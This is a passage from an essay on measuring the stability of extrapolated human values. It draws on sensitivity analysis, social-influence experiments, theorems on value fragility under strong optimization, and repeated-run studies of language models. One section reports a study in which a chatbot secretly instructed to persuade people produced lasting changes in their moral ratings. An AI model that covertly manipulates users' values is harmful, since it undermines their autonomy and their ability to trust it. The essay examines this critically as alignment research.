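Specification-curve analysis is a similar method. It arranges the results from smallest to largest and marks below each one the choices that produced it, so readers can see whether the larger results share any choices.

For extrapolated volition, this means running every defensible combination of settings and publishing all the outcomes. The four-row table about leaving the village is a very small example. A larger one might have three lengths of reflection, two orders of lessons, two sets of companions and four degrees of reduced hatred, making 48 combinations. Suppose Fred objects to being turned into paperclips in all 48, but wants to leave the village in only 12, all of which have thirty years of reflection. In the other four combinations with thirty years of reflection, the elders are his companions and he learns history first.

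The table gives more information than an average would. It shows that the objection to paperclips doesn't depend on any of the choices listed. The length of reflection matters most to whether Fred should leave, though the elders and the history lessons also matter in one corner of the table. Clusters remain visible, and the table requires neither probabilities for the settings nor numerical outcomes.

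Testing every combination of idealization settings takes many runs. Ten settings with three values each produce 59,049 combinations, and each combination needs several runs if chance affects the result. An AI could test a random sample of combinations instead, but the sample might miss a rare and terrible outcome.

Counting the results also reintroduces probabilities. A reader may take "Fred leaves in 12 of 48 combinations" to mean a 25 per cent chance, which is correct only if all the combinations deserve equal weight. In the smaller example, Fred leaves in one combination out of four. If the analyst adds reflections of 31 and 32 years, and these give the same results as 30, he leaves in three out of eight. The share rises from 25 to 37.5 per cent even though the new lengths are nearly the same as one already on the list.

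An analyst can also bias the results by adding or omitting choices. *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses* (2025) proposes asking many researchers which choices to include. A crowd could help here by suggesting procedures that an AI's developers had overlooked. But researchers who study the same data are usually trying to estimate the same quantity, and they can test a method on artificial data where they know the right answer. People who disagree about how Fred should reflect can't test their procedures this way, because they have no simulated Fred whose correct volition they already know.

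Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious* that researchers' choices are often defensible "yet rarely grounded in strong theoretical rationale". This description fits idealization settings rather well. A multiverse analysis shows how such choices affect the results, but it can't provide a rationale for them.

### Who sets the probabilities?

Every Sobol index depends on the ranges and probabilities in step 2. *Sensitivity auditing* (Lo Piano et al., 2023) lists the choices an analyst has to make, including which inputs to treat as uncertain and what range and distribution to give each one. Engineers can often base the range and distribution on measurements, such as strength tests on a hundred similar steel cables.

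A 50 per cent probability for thirty years of reflection is harder to interpret. If there is a correct length of reflection, the figure could be the AI's confidence that the correct length is thirty years. If there isn't, the figure is a weight, a value judgement about how much influence thirty-year Freds should have compared with three-year Freds, and repeated runs can't test that judgement.

The weights can completely change the result. The next table uses the example about leaving the village again, with different probabilities for the same two settings:

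| Chance of 30 years | Chance of lessons about elsewhere | Share of runs in which Fred leaves | First-order index for years | First-order index for lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9% | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9% | 0.89 | 0.01 |

In the second row, almost every version of Fred reflects for thirty years, so his answer depends mainly on whether he has the lessons. In the third row, almost every version has the lessons, so his answer depends mainly on how long he reflects. Two analysts could therefore agree about what Fred would conclude under every combination of settings and still disagree about which setting caused nearly all the variation.

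The range an analyst chooses for a setting also affects its share of the variance. Suppose two settings each have a linear effect on a numerical outcome, don't interact, and account for half the variance each. If the analyst doubles the range of one, its share rises to four-fifths, because the variance it causes grows with the square of its range.

Analysts may have reasons to prefer one answer. An honest analysis can produce an embarrassingly wide range of results. The 2017 version of the review by Saltelli and colleagues cites the economist Edward Leamer's concern that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs to make the output look better. A company that wanted its AI to act could drop the thirty-year reflections and report that Fred always stays. Sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis for politically important models, requires checking whether anyone has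 inflated or deflated the uncertainties. Idealization settings have no measured range, so the check would have to compare the chosen ranges with those that other people consider reasonable.

Another option is to report bounds. Suppose people can't agree on the two probabilities in Fred's example, but accept that each lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The share of runs in which he leaves is then between 1 and 81 per cent, and the first-order index for either setting is between 0.01 and 0.89. Reporting only "25 per cent" would hide most of this disagreement.

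Bounds this wide show that the evidence doesn't settle whether most runs favour leaving. People can narrow them without agreeing on the exact weights. If everyone accepts that neither probability is above 0.7, then Fred leaves in at most 49 per cent of runs, and they can agree that staying was the more common conclusion.

The limits on the probabilities are value judgements too. If one person insists that Fred must reflect for thirty years and have the lessons, and another allows neither, the bounds run from 0 to 100 per cent. The AI could then publish the table of outcomes without weights, along with the regret each idealized Fred would feel if the AI followed a different one.

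## Small perturbations, the order of experience and multiple endpoints

A sensitivity index averages over the whole range of a setting, so it doesn't show whether Fred's answer changes gradually across that range or flips at a single point. If it flips, two nearly identical versions of Fred could reflect in the same way and end up with opposite values.

### A toy equation

Let x stand for Fred's view about the village harvest. At 1 he wants to share everything, at −1 he wants each household to keep what it grows, and at 0 he is undecided. Suppose his view changes as he reflects according to

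dx/dt = x − x³

The left side is how fast his view changes. The term x pushes him further in whichever direction he already leans, as if he mainly noticed the arguments for his own side. The term x³ is negligible near 0 but grows quickly, and it stops him at 1 or −1. Nobody has shown that people reflect like this, but the equation is one of the simplest in which a small difference can have a large effect.

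If Fred starts at 0.01, he reaches 0.48 by time 4 and 0.97 by time 6, and then settles at 1. If he starts at −0.01, he does the reverse and settles at −1. Starts of 0.50 and 0.52 are just as far apart, but both lead to 1:

| Time | Gap between starts of 0.01 and −0.01 | Gap between starts of 0.50 and 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.00005 |
| 6 | 1.94 | less than 0.000001 |

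An endpoint is a set of values that further reflection doesn't change, and its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. The basin of 1 contains every positive number, and the basin of −1 contains every negative number. Zero is also an endpoint, because if Fred is exactly undecided he stays undecided, but the slightest disturbance sends him to 1 or −1. An AI that only checked whether more reflection changed Fred's mind would accept 0 as readily as 1. To tell them apart, it would have to shift his values slightly and see whether they returned.

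A small gap grows at a rate of 1 − 3x². At 0 the rate is 1, so the gap multiplies by about 2.7 in each unit of time. At 1 and −1 the rate is −2, so the gap shrinks to about 14 per cent of its size in the same time.

A high growth rate at the start doesn't mean that two Freds will end up apart. Starts of 0.01 and 0.03 drift until they are 0.40 apart, twenty times the original gap, and then both arrive at 1. An AI that stopped the reflection halfway would report a serious disagreement that more time would have removed. The long-run average of the growth rate, called the Lyapunov exponent, can hide a lasting disagreement. It is −2 for starts of both 0.01 and −0.01, because each Fred spends nearly all his time close to an endpoint, so both starts look stable even though they lead to different endpoints. It is safer to take two starts a stated distance apart and check whether they finish in the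 same place.

The AI also has to do this at many starting points. Suppose it picks random pairs of starting points between −1 and 1, always 0.02 apart. About one pair in 100 has a point on each side of 0 and ends 2 apart, while the rest end together. Reflection therefore removes nearly all of the small differences and multiplies a few by a hundred. The average final gap is still about 0.02, the same as the initial gap, so the average alone would suggest that reflection has no effect on small differences.

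Errors in measuring Fred have equally uneven effects. Suppose the AI can measure x to within 0.05. If the reading is 0.50, the endpoint is certain. If the reading is 0.01, the true value could be from −0.04 to 0.06, and if all these values are equally likely, there is a 40 per cent chance that Fred will end at −1.

The order of his experiences can matter too. Suppose Fred starts at exactly 0 and has two conversations, one with a generous aunt that adds 0.2 to x and one with a thrifty uncle that subtracts 0.2. If the conversations happen back to back, they cancel. But if he talks to his aunt and then reflects for two units of time, he reaches 0.83 before he meets his uncle, who only brings him down to 0.63, and he ends at 1. If he talks to his uncle first and reflects for the same time before meeting his aunt, he ends at −1. This is called path dependence, because the same two conversations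 lead to different outcomes depending on their order.

### Why Yudkowsky accepted several endpoints

The toy equation illustrates a possibility that Yudkowsky left open in 2004, that different starting definitions of volition would fall into different "self-consistent attractors". If the equation were dx/dt = 0.5 − x instead, every starting value would lead to 0.5.

Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers' choices might have a huge impact on the destiny of the human species, but so might a bird chirping in their window, a science fiction novel or a webcomic. He had started thinking about volitional models when he read Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. The bird disturbs the people who write the extrapolation procedure, so it changes the idealization settings and not Fred.

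Yudkowsky was content with several possible endpoints if each was satisfactory and the best by its own criterion: "As long as we end up in a Nice Place to Live." Someone has to choose a starting point, and even leaving decisions to humanity is a decision. Programmers will inevitably have some influence, but they can avoid using it for their own benefit. History has always depended on accidents, so an AI that inherited some of this dependence would not introduce anything new.

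This is a reasonable attitude to a choice between two good futures, but it is less comforting if some endpoints are bad. Suppose that sharing the harvest would get the village through a famine, while keeping it would leave a third of the villagers to starve. The Fred at −1 might still approve of his own values, even though whether those villagers starved had depended on a bird.

### Rerunning a music chart

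History happens only once, so it is hard to know how much depends on accidents. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, imagined trying to persuade a Harry Potter fan that the first book, which eight publishers had rejected, could just as easily have flopped. Settling the argument would require rerunning history several times. Experimenters can do something similar on a small scale by placing people in parallel groups that don't know about one another.

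The best-known experiment of this kind comes from Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 unknown songs, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. Others also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own "world" had downloaded each song. Eight worlds, each starting with no downloads, showed these counts, and one independent world did not. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world that had counts and 1,400 in each independent world. The songs appeared in random order the first time, but the second time the most popular songs came first in the worlds with counts.

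To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. This is the expected difference between runs, with each world treated as a run. To estimate how much two groups would differ by chance, they split the independent visitors into random halves 1,000 times. In both experiments, the worlds with counts differed from one another more than the random halves did, and ranking the songs by popularity made the differences larger. The songs that did best in the independent world rarely did badly in the others, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

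Salganik and colleagues pointed out that people who see more of each other's choices will seem to agree more about which songs are good. Someone who visited only one world would find a clear set of hits and might think their success was inevitable. An AI that simulated a society only once might likewise think the outcome it saw was inevitable.

Salganik and Watts repeated the experiment with 2,930 new participants, 63 per cent of them aged 35 or older, and found similar results. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), which involved 12,207 people, they had inverted the popularity counts, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

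These findings look like strong evidence for lasting path dependence, but a reanalysis by van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, suggests that much of the effect was temporary. An inferior option can keep its lead only if

probability that the next person chooses it ≥ share of earlier people who chose it

Suppose only 15 per cent of people would choose song A over song B if they decided alone, but by accident 95 per cent of the first listeners choose A. If later listeners go halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose A. This smaller majority has less influence on the people who come next, so A's share keeps falling until most listeners choose B.

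In 15 of the 16 worlds from the 2006 experiments, popularity matched quality more closely in the second half of the downloads than in the first. "Quality" here means popularity among people who chose alone. In the experiment with randomly ordered songs, the rank correlation between popularity and quality was between 0.57 and 0.69 in the first half and between 0.73 and 0.81 in the second. Without any influence from the download counts, it would have been about 0.79. The effect of inverting the chart was also wearing off. Among later visitors to the two worlds with the inverted chart, the best song was already ahead of the worst, by 75 downloads to 74 in one and 99 to 58 in the other. Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with seven pairs of pictures, song fragments and texts, in which the less appealing option began with an artificial lead but the more appealing one eventually won every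 time.

### Opinions that stay where they fall

*Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar experiment on political opinions, which had different results. The researchers asked 2,271 American Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with 20 statements on unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They chose issues on which the parties had little existing disagreement. In eight worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far, and in two others they could not.

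Seeing this information increased the average gap between the parties from about 8–10 percentage points to 21–29. But on 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were the more supportive party in some worlds and Republicans in others. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties had swapped sides 49 per cent of the time, about as often as would be expected by chance.

The first ten people to answer had a large effect. Their partisan split on an issue correlated at 0.67 with the split among later participants, compared with 0.18 for the split in the independent worlds. Macy and colleagues compared the first, middle and last thirds of participants and found no sign that the worlds were converging, though they couldn't rule out convergence in a longer experiment.

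They repeated the study with 2,310 people as a game with a $100 prize. Before giving their own opinions, players had to choose an explanation for their party's position and predict which party would be more likely to agree. The researchers expected the prize to strengthen social influence, but the influence seems to have weakened. The opinions of the first ten players now predicted the later split less well (a correlation of 0.42) than the independent worlds did (0.69). The extra tasks may have made people think more about the statements and less about the crowd. If so, that is encouraging for extrapolation, because a procedure could ask people to consider the reasons for a view before they learn who holds it.

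The way each experiment displayed popularity may explain why songs recovered and opinions did not. The music site showed exact counts, so every download of a good song slightly narrowed the lead of a bad one. Macy and colleagues showed only which party was ahead, so a lead of one vote had the same influence as a lead of a hundred.

In *The marginal majority effect* (2024), Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues identified a jump in influence at the moment one option overtakes another as the condition for getting stuck with an inferior option. The inferior option almost always kept its lead when the jump was larger than the effect of quality, and rarely did otherwise. For example, suppose 60 per cent of people would choose the better of two options if they decided alone. If being behind lowers an option's share of choices by 5 percentage points, 55 per cent still choose the better one and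 it soon takes the lead. If the drop is 15 points, only 45 per cent choose it and it stays behind.

There is also a social model that closely resembles the toy equation. In an example from *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), each newcomer asks three randomly chosen predecessors which of two options they picked, and follows the majority with probability p. If p is below 5/6, the population settles at an even split whatever the first few people do. Above 5/6, the even split becomes unstable and two other endpoints appear, at shares of

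(1 ± √((6p − 5)/(2p − 1)))/2

At p = 0.82 there is one endpoint, at 50 per cent. Increasing conformity slightly, to p = 0.85, produces two endpoints, at about 31 and 69 per cent, and chance events early on can determine which one the population reaches. An experimenter who varied the starting opinions but kept p at 0.82 would never find the two endpoints.

Social influence can also be harmless if options are presented well. *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (2015) argues that a market that lists products by quality is only slightly unpredictable, even if people can see what others chose. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) cites an experiment in which the ranking of items contributed more to unpredictability than social influence did. It also cites an experiment in a supervised computer laboratory that found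 no evidence of an effect from social influence.

None of the people in these experiments knew more, thought for longer or became more like the people they wished to be. They made quick choices about songs and unfamiliar policies, and most would probably hold their deepest commitments more firmly. But the designs would suit a simulated society. An AI could let some groups of extrapolated people see each other's conclusions while others reflected alone, then compare the differences between groups with the differences between random halves of the solitary thinkers. The solitary thinkers' views would not necessarily be the right ones, since CEV is meant to extrapolate people together.

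### Noise and considered change

One person's answers to the same moral question can change from day to day. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, such as their number of dependent children, their years on the waiting list and how much they drank. Each session contained 60 choices, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

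On average, people gave an answer other than their most common one 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. At 20 per cent, two of a person's answers picked at random would differ about 32 per cent of the time if the answers were independent. People were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient and least consistent when the case involved many trade-offs.

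The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, which can help show whether unstable answers reflect a change in how the person weighs the factors. Of the 404 participants, 55 gave relatively unstable answers although their models stayed fairly stable, which suggests that they kept the same priorities and wavered over close cases. Another 153 had both relatively unstable answers and relatively unstable models. The error rate of a model trained on one person's choices was about 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable in both.

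Even a clear change in someone's priorities may be hard to interpret. Some participants relied on fewer factors as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired.

The AI can at least estimate the noise by repeating its questions. Suppose Fred contradicts himself on 10 per cent of cases within a single afternoon. If his answers two weeks apart also differ on 10 per cent, there is no sign that his views have changed. If they differ on 40 per cent, momentary wavering doesn't explain the whole difference. The cause could still be a bad mood that lasted all day, so the AI would need to question Fred on several afternoons in each period and ask for his reasons.

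A lasting change isn't necessarily a considered one, as Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found with 53 participants in Hong Kong in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Participants rated on a scale from 1 to 9 how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. It argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. They discussed four other acts with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

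| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The changes were still present after two weeks. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so the apparent growth in the changes could be due to chance. The effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts was inconsistent.

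The persuasive chatbot always pushed people towards the middle of the scale. Unusually high or low ratings tend to drift there anyway when someone repeats a measurement, which could explain the shift, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation. The neutral conversations are only a partial check on it, because their average rating began near the middle. The evidence that people didn't notice the persuasion is weaker. They rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and equally convincing, but someone could notice an attempt at persuasion without liking the chatbot any less.

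The toy equation shows why persistence is a poor test of whether a change reflects good reasons. If Fred is at 0.5 and a conversation lowers him by 0.4, he is still above 0 and will recover completely. If it lowers him by 0.6, he goes to −1 and stays there. The second conversation has a permanent effect because it moves him below 0, and its arguments may be no better. A better test would be to tell Fred how the chatbot chose its side, let him hear the opposite case, and see whether he keeps his new view. In the study, the chatbot's instructions determined which way each person moved, so an AI that used similar conversations to help people reflect could end up measuring the effect of its own prompts.

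### How optimization enlarges differences in values

The small differences discussed so far grew during reflection. They can grow again when a powerful AI acts on the result. Even if Fred's two endpoints are nearly the same, which one the AI follows may matter, depending on where they differ and how hard the AI optimizes.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) proved several theorems about this in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. Let f(x) be the value that people place on a state of the world x, g(x) the value that an AI places on it, and k the AI's optimizing power. At k = 0, the AI leaves the probabilities of the states unchanged. As k increases, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum. The function g is "catastrophic" for f if increasing k without limit always drives the expected value of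 f to its minimum, whatever the initial probabilities and the method of optimization.

Their example is an AI that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible states at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. The AI agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. One of the optimizers they describe multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(kg) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the four states are equally likely at first, it gives these results:

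| Optimizing power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 |

A weak optimizer does little harm with the wrong values, and a strong one almost guarantees the crash.

The theorems concern how much agreement would rule out such a g. Suppose there are finitely many states, people don't value them all equally, and none is perfect (has a value of 1). Then a catastrophic g exists if the AI may be wrong about even one state. The proof takes the state people like least and raises its value to 1. Perfect states give some protection. If people assign at least three different values and consider 20 of 100 states perfect, a catastrophic g has to be wrong about at least 21 states, because it must also lower the value of every perfect state.

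When states vary continuously, g can be catastrophic however rarely it differs from f by more than some tolerance. This result from Cross and colleagues assumes that f and g are continuous, that both range from 0 to 1, and that a tester samples states from a smooth probability distribution. A catastrophic g can follow f almost everywhere but have a spike at the worst state, narrow enough that the tester nearly always misses it.

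Another theorem covers an AI that cares about all the right things in the wrong proportions. Suppose a restaurant can divide one unit of effort between customer satisfaction, a, and the number of meals, b. People value 2a + b and the AI values a + 2b. The AI puts all the effort into meals, which gives people a value of 1 when they could have had 2. Call a combination efficient if nobody can have more of one thing without less of another. In general, if the possible combinations are bounded, some AI of this kind will reduce human value to a given level or below exactly when some efficient combination has a value at or below that level. Because the AI wants more of everything people want, it never wastes resources, but it may choose the efficient combination they like least.

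These results apply to extrapolated volition if f and g are the values of two idealized Freds, and neither set of values has to be correct. The theorems then imply that the Freds produced by two runs can agree about almost every state while one's favourite world is the other's worst.

But a large change in the outcome doesn't always mean a large loss. If people valued 1.01a + b and the AI valued a + 1.01b, the AI would still put everything into meals instead of satisfaction, but people would lose less than 1 per cent of the possible value. More generally, if two value functions never differ by more than 0.01 on any state, maximizing one loses at most 0.02 as measured by the other. The catastrophic functions don't meet this condition because they differ enormously on a few states. For a strong optimizer, the size of the largest disagreement between two Freds therefore matters much more than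 how often they disagree.

The theorems show that catastrophic value functions exist, not that an AI is likely to have one. Cross and colleagues call the function with the spike "not particularly natural" and expect that close agreement would usually produce well-aligned values. Estimating the danger would require knowing how probable each g is, which Cross and colleagues leave to future work. A real AI would also have limited power, whereas the theorems describe what happens as power grows without bound.

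They suggest designs that optimize less strongly, such as the quantilizer, which chooses at random from a top-rated share of its options. Suppose an AI has 1,000 plans and wrongly ranks a disastrous one first. A maximizer always picks that plan, while a quantilizer that chooses evenly among its top 100 picks it 1 per cent of the time. The drawback is that the quantilizer usually passes over the best plan as well.

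## Repeated runs with language models as simulated deliberators

Language models are a practical way to test these measuring methods. Researchers can run a model through the same deliberation hundreds of times, with one condition changed and no memory of earlier attempts, whereas experiments on people need a new, comparable group for every rerun. These experiments measure how models vary, but not anyone's extrapolated volition, because no model is a faithful copy of a person and nobody has idealized one as CEV requires.

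In the earlier notation for a run, the starting state s is the model and any persona it plays. The settings t include the wording of the question and how long the model reasons. The environment e includes the other participants and the rules of their discussion. Chance, w, comes mostly from the model drawing each word or part of a word at random from the likely continuations. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws the less likely ones. At temperature 0 it should always draw the most likely one, though in practice its answers still vary a little.

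### Asking again and asking differently

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, distinguish two kinds of stability. They offered models a choice between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens of an imaginary currency and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and repeated each choice 50 times. A model's certainty equivalent is the payment at which it switches from the gamble to the sure payment. A model that maximizes expected tokens would choose the gamble over 9 tokens but might accept 10, which gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.5.

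**Sampling stability** is how little the certainty equivalent varies when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. **Perturbation stability** is how little it varies when the prompt changes in ways that should not matter, such as the order of the options, the answer format (free text or multiple choice), and the wording of the gamble. Mikaelson and colleagues score the first by a standard deviation and the second by the largest difference between versions of the prompt, so low scores mean high stability.

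Sampling stability corresponds to spread, because only w changes. Perturbation stability corresponds to only part of between-setting variation, the part caused by changes that give Fred no reason to change his mind, such as swapping the order of two options. Other changes, such as thirty years of reflection, might give him good reasons. Someone has to decide which changes are irrelevant, and the answer isn't always clear. For example, one of the supposedly irrelevant changes was a sentence saying that a financial adviser would review the answer, which some people would treat as a reason for caution.

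The two scores are also hard to compare because the largest difference tends to grow with the number of versions tested. If certainty equivalents varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the largest difference would average about 0.1 among two versions and about 0.4 among 37, the number of rewordings in the study. Leaving out the most variable fifth of the versions, as the study did for rewordings, reduces this problem. An AI studying Fred could avoid it by using the expected difference between two runs, first with the same settings and then with different ones.

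The study covered fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. Both kinds of variation mostly fell from one generation to the next and were smaller in larger models, though some of the smaller models were exceptions. The full-size models also became closer to risk-neutral. Their certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

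More recent models from different companies varied by very different amounts, here in tokens:

| Model | Same prompt again | Options swapped | Amounts shown together or separately | Different reply format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper describes Claude Opus 5 as the most stable of the four models, but it was the least stable, because the numbers are standard deviations and differences, and higher values mean less stability.

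Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more stable because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however someone words the question. Older models were closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the amounts together or reasoned before answering, both of which make the calculation easier. Other simple rules also seem to keep answers stable. For example, when a scenario stated that a low outcome would close a bridge, models avoided the gamble and rewording hardly affected their answers. Rewording had a much larger effect when the scenario didn't state the harm.

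If this explanation is right, the trend is weak evidence about questions that have no formula. Even for gambles, the stable answer didn't hold at large stakes. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble's expected value was $10, but when it was $10 million, the model's certainty equivalent was about 8 per cent lower.

### Do the values change or only the answers?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested stability across a much wider range of preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility to each outcome. They then checked whether superficial changes altered the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The changes included asking in seven languages, adding typing errors, rephrasing the question, relabelling the options and placing the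 question after long stretches of unrelated programming work.

The average utilities stayed highly correlated throughout, and correlations stayed above 0.99 when the temperature changed. The method can detect larger differences. When a model played different American politicians, the correlation was 0.98 between Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez but only 0.13 between Sanders and Donald Trump. Changing s therefore affected the utilities far more than changing the parts of t that should be irrelevant.

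A high correlation can still hide a dangerous change. Suppose 500 outcomes have utilities with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new wording moves one outcome from −3 to 3. The correlation between the old and new utilities is still 0.96, but an outcome from the bottom of the list is now near the top. The size of the largest change is therefore worth reporting along with the correlation, because it matters most to a strong optimizer.

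The order of the options sometimes strongly affected GPT-4o's choices. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labeled A. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that always picking A indicates indifference when the model has to choose. Treating such answers as an even split made the fitted utilities better at predicting the model's other choices. Reversals of this kind matter little. In Fred's case, two runs rated the orchard and the school almost equally, and the regret from either choice was small.

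### Thinking for longer

Many models can either answer at once or write out some reasoning first. This is a crude version of the "thought faster" clause in CEV. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) compared the two modes in five models on 100 moral scenarios, including trolley problems and current policy dilemmas. Each model gave three answers per scenario in each mode, along with a label for the ethical framework behind it, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties). Madur then compared the most common answers:

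| Model | Verdict changed | Framework changed | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 9% | 33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1% | 10% | 532 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6% | 11% | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8% | 19% | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 15% | 2,639 |

Tokens are the word fragments that models write. Claude's reasoning averaged a sentence or two, and Qwen's was 80 times as long, so the table doesn't show which model's judgements are most sensitive to a given amount of thought.

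Some of the changed verdicts may be due to chance. Within a single mode, a model's three verdicts disagreed on between 0 and 7 of the 100 scenarios. If a model were evenly split on nine scenarios and certain about the rest, its three answers would disagree on about seven of the nine, and its majority verdict would differ between modes on four or five of them even if reasoning had no effect. Changes on 6 to 9 per cent of scenarios are therefore not much larger than chance could produce. Fifty answers in each mode would distinguish an effect of reasoning from chance much better than three.

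The models disagreed about 21 of the scenarios when they answered immediately. When they reasoned first, an average of 6.7 of the 10 pairs of models agreed on these scenarios, up from 5.4. This would fit Yudkowsky's expectation that better thinking removes some disagreements, but the evidence is weak. Madur notes that the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests in the study. Some increase was also likely in any second measurement, because these scenarios were chosen for their disagreement and part of that disagreement was probably noise. Across all 100 scenarios, agreement barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

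### Thinking in company

Extrapolating people who have "grown up farther together" means letting them influence one another. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) compared models that judged moral dilemmas alone with groups of two or three copies of the same model. The groups talked for six rounds, and then each copy reflected privately. Six models rated how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, from 1 to 7, and the researchers repeated each trial three times.

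Group discussion multiplied the odds of a higher rating by about 1.4 overall (0.31 in log-odds). In personal dilemmas, such as pushing someone to their death to save five others, it multiplied them by about 1.8 (0.594). Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch. Separate estimates for the six models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

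Human groups shift in the same direction, but apparently for a different reason. Earlier research attributed the human shift to greater concern for consequences. Groups of models instead became either less sensitive to moral norms or more impartial between strangers and people close to them. A simulation could therefore match the average change in a human group and still mispredict the group's answer to a new question where these reasons lead to different answers.

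The groups also had more rounds of discussion than the solo models, so interaction may not have caused the whole effect. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, show how to check. They gave models the personas of Korean citizens and had them debate policy questions in rooms of six for three rounds. They then reran the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each participant saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of six models, the rooms ended with nearly the same average balance of opinion either way, so much of the group's apparent influence didn't depend on participants seeing each other's contributions.

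With GPT-6 Sol, the researchers also started some rooms with everyone on one side, some with everyone on the other, and some evenly split. On six of seven questions, all three kinds of room ended close together. A single endpoint would make extrapolation easy, but the endpoints here may be a product of the model, since on five of the seven questions the Korean public's actual opinion lay outside the range where the rooms ended. More runs of the same model would not reveal this.

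The rules of a discussion can affect its outcome even when the participants stay the same. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. They chose disputes that human commenters disagreed about. In the synchronous format, two models gave verdicts at the same time, read each other's explanations and then gave verdicts again, for up to four rounds. In the round-robin format, they took turns, so the second model saw the first one's verdict before giving its own.

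In synchronous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1 per cent of disputes against Claude and 0.6 per cent against Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28 to 41 per cent. GPT-4.1 seemed less stubborn when it spoke after Claude. The two then agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when they answered simultaneously and about 40 per cent when Claude spoke second.

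A statistical model of all the debates separated each language model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow the others. GPT-4.1's odds of giving a verdict were multiplied by 8.3 if it had already given that verdict, and by 9.2 for each other model that had just given it in the same round. Claude's odds hardly changed in response to the other models' verdicts. GPT-4.1 therefore looked stubborn or compliant depending on whether it gave its first verdict before or after hearing from the others. If people behave similarly, an extrapolation procedure that makes Fred announce his view first may get a different answer from one that lets him listen first.

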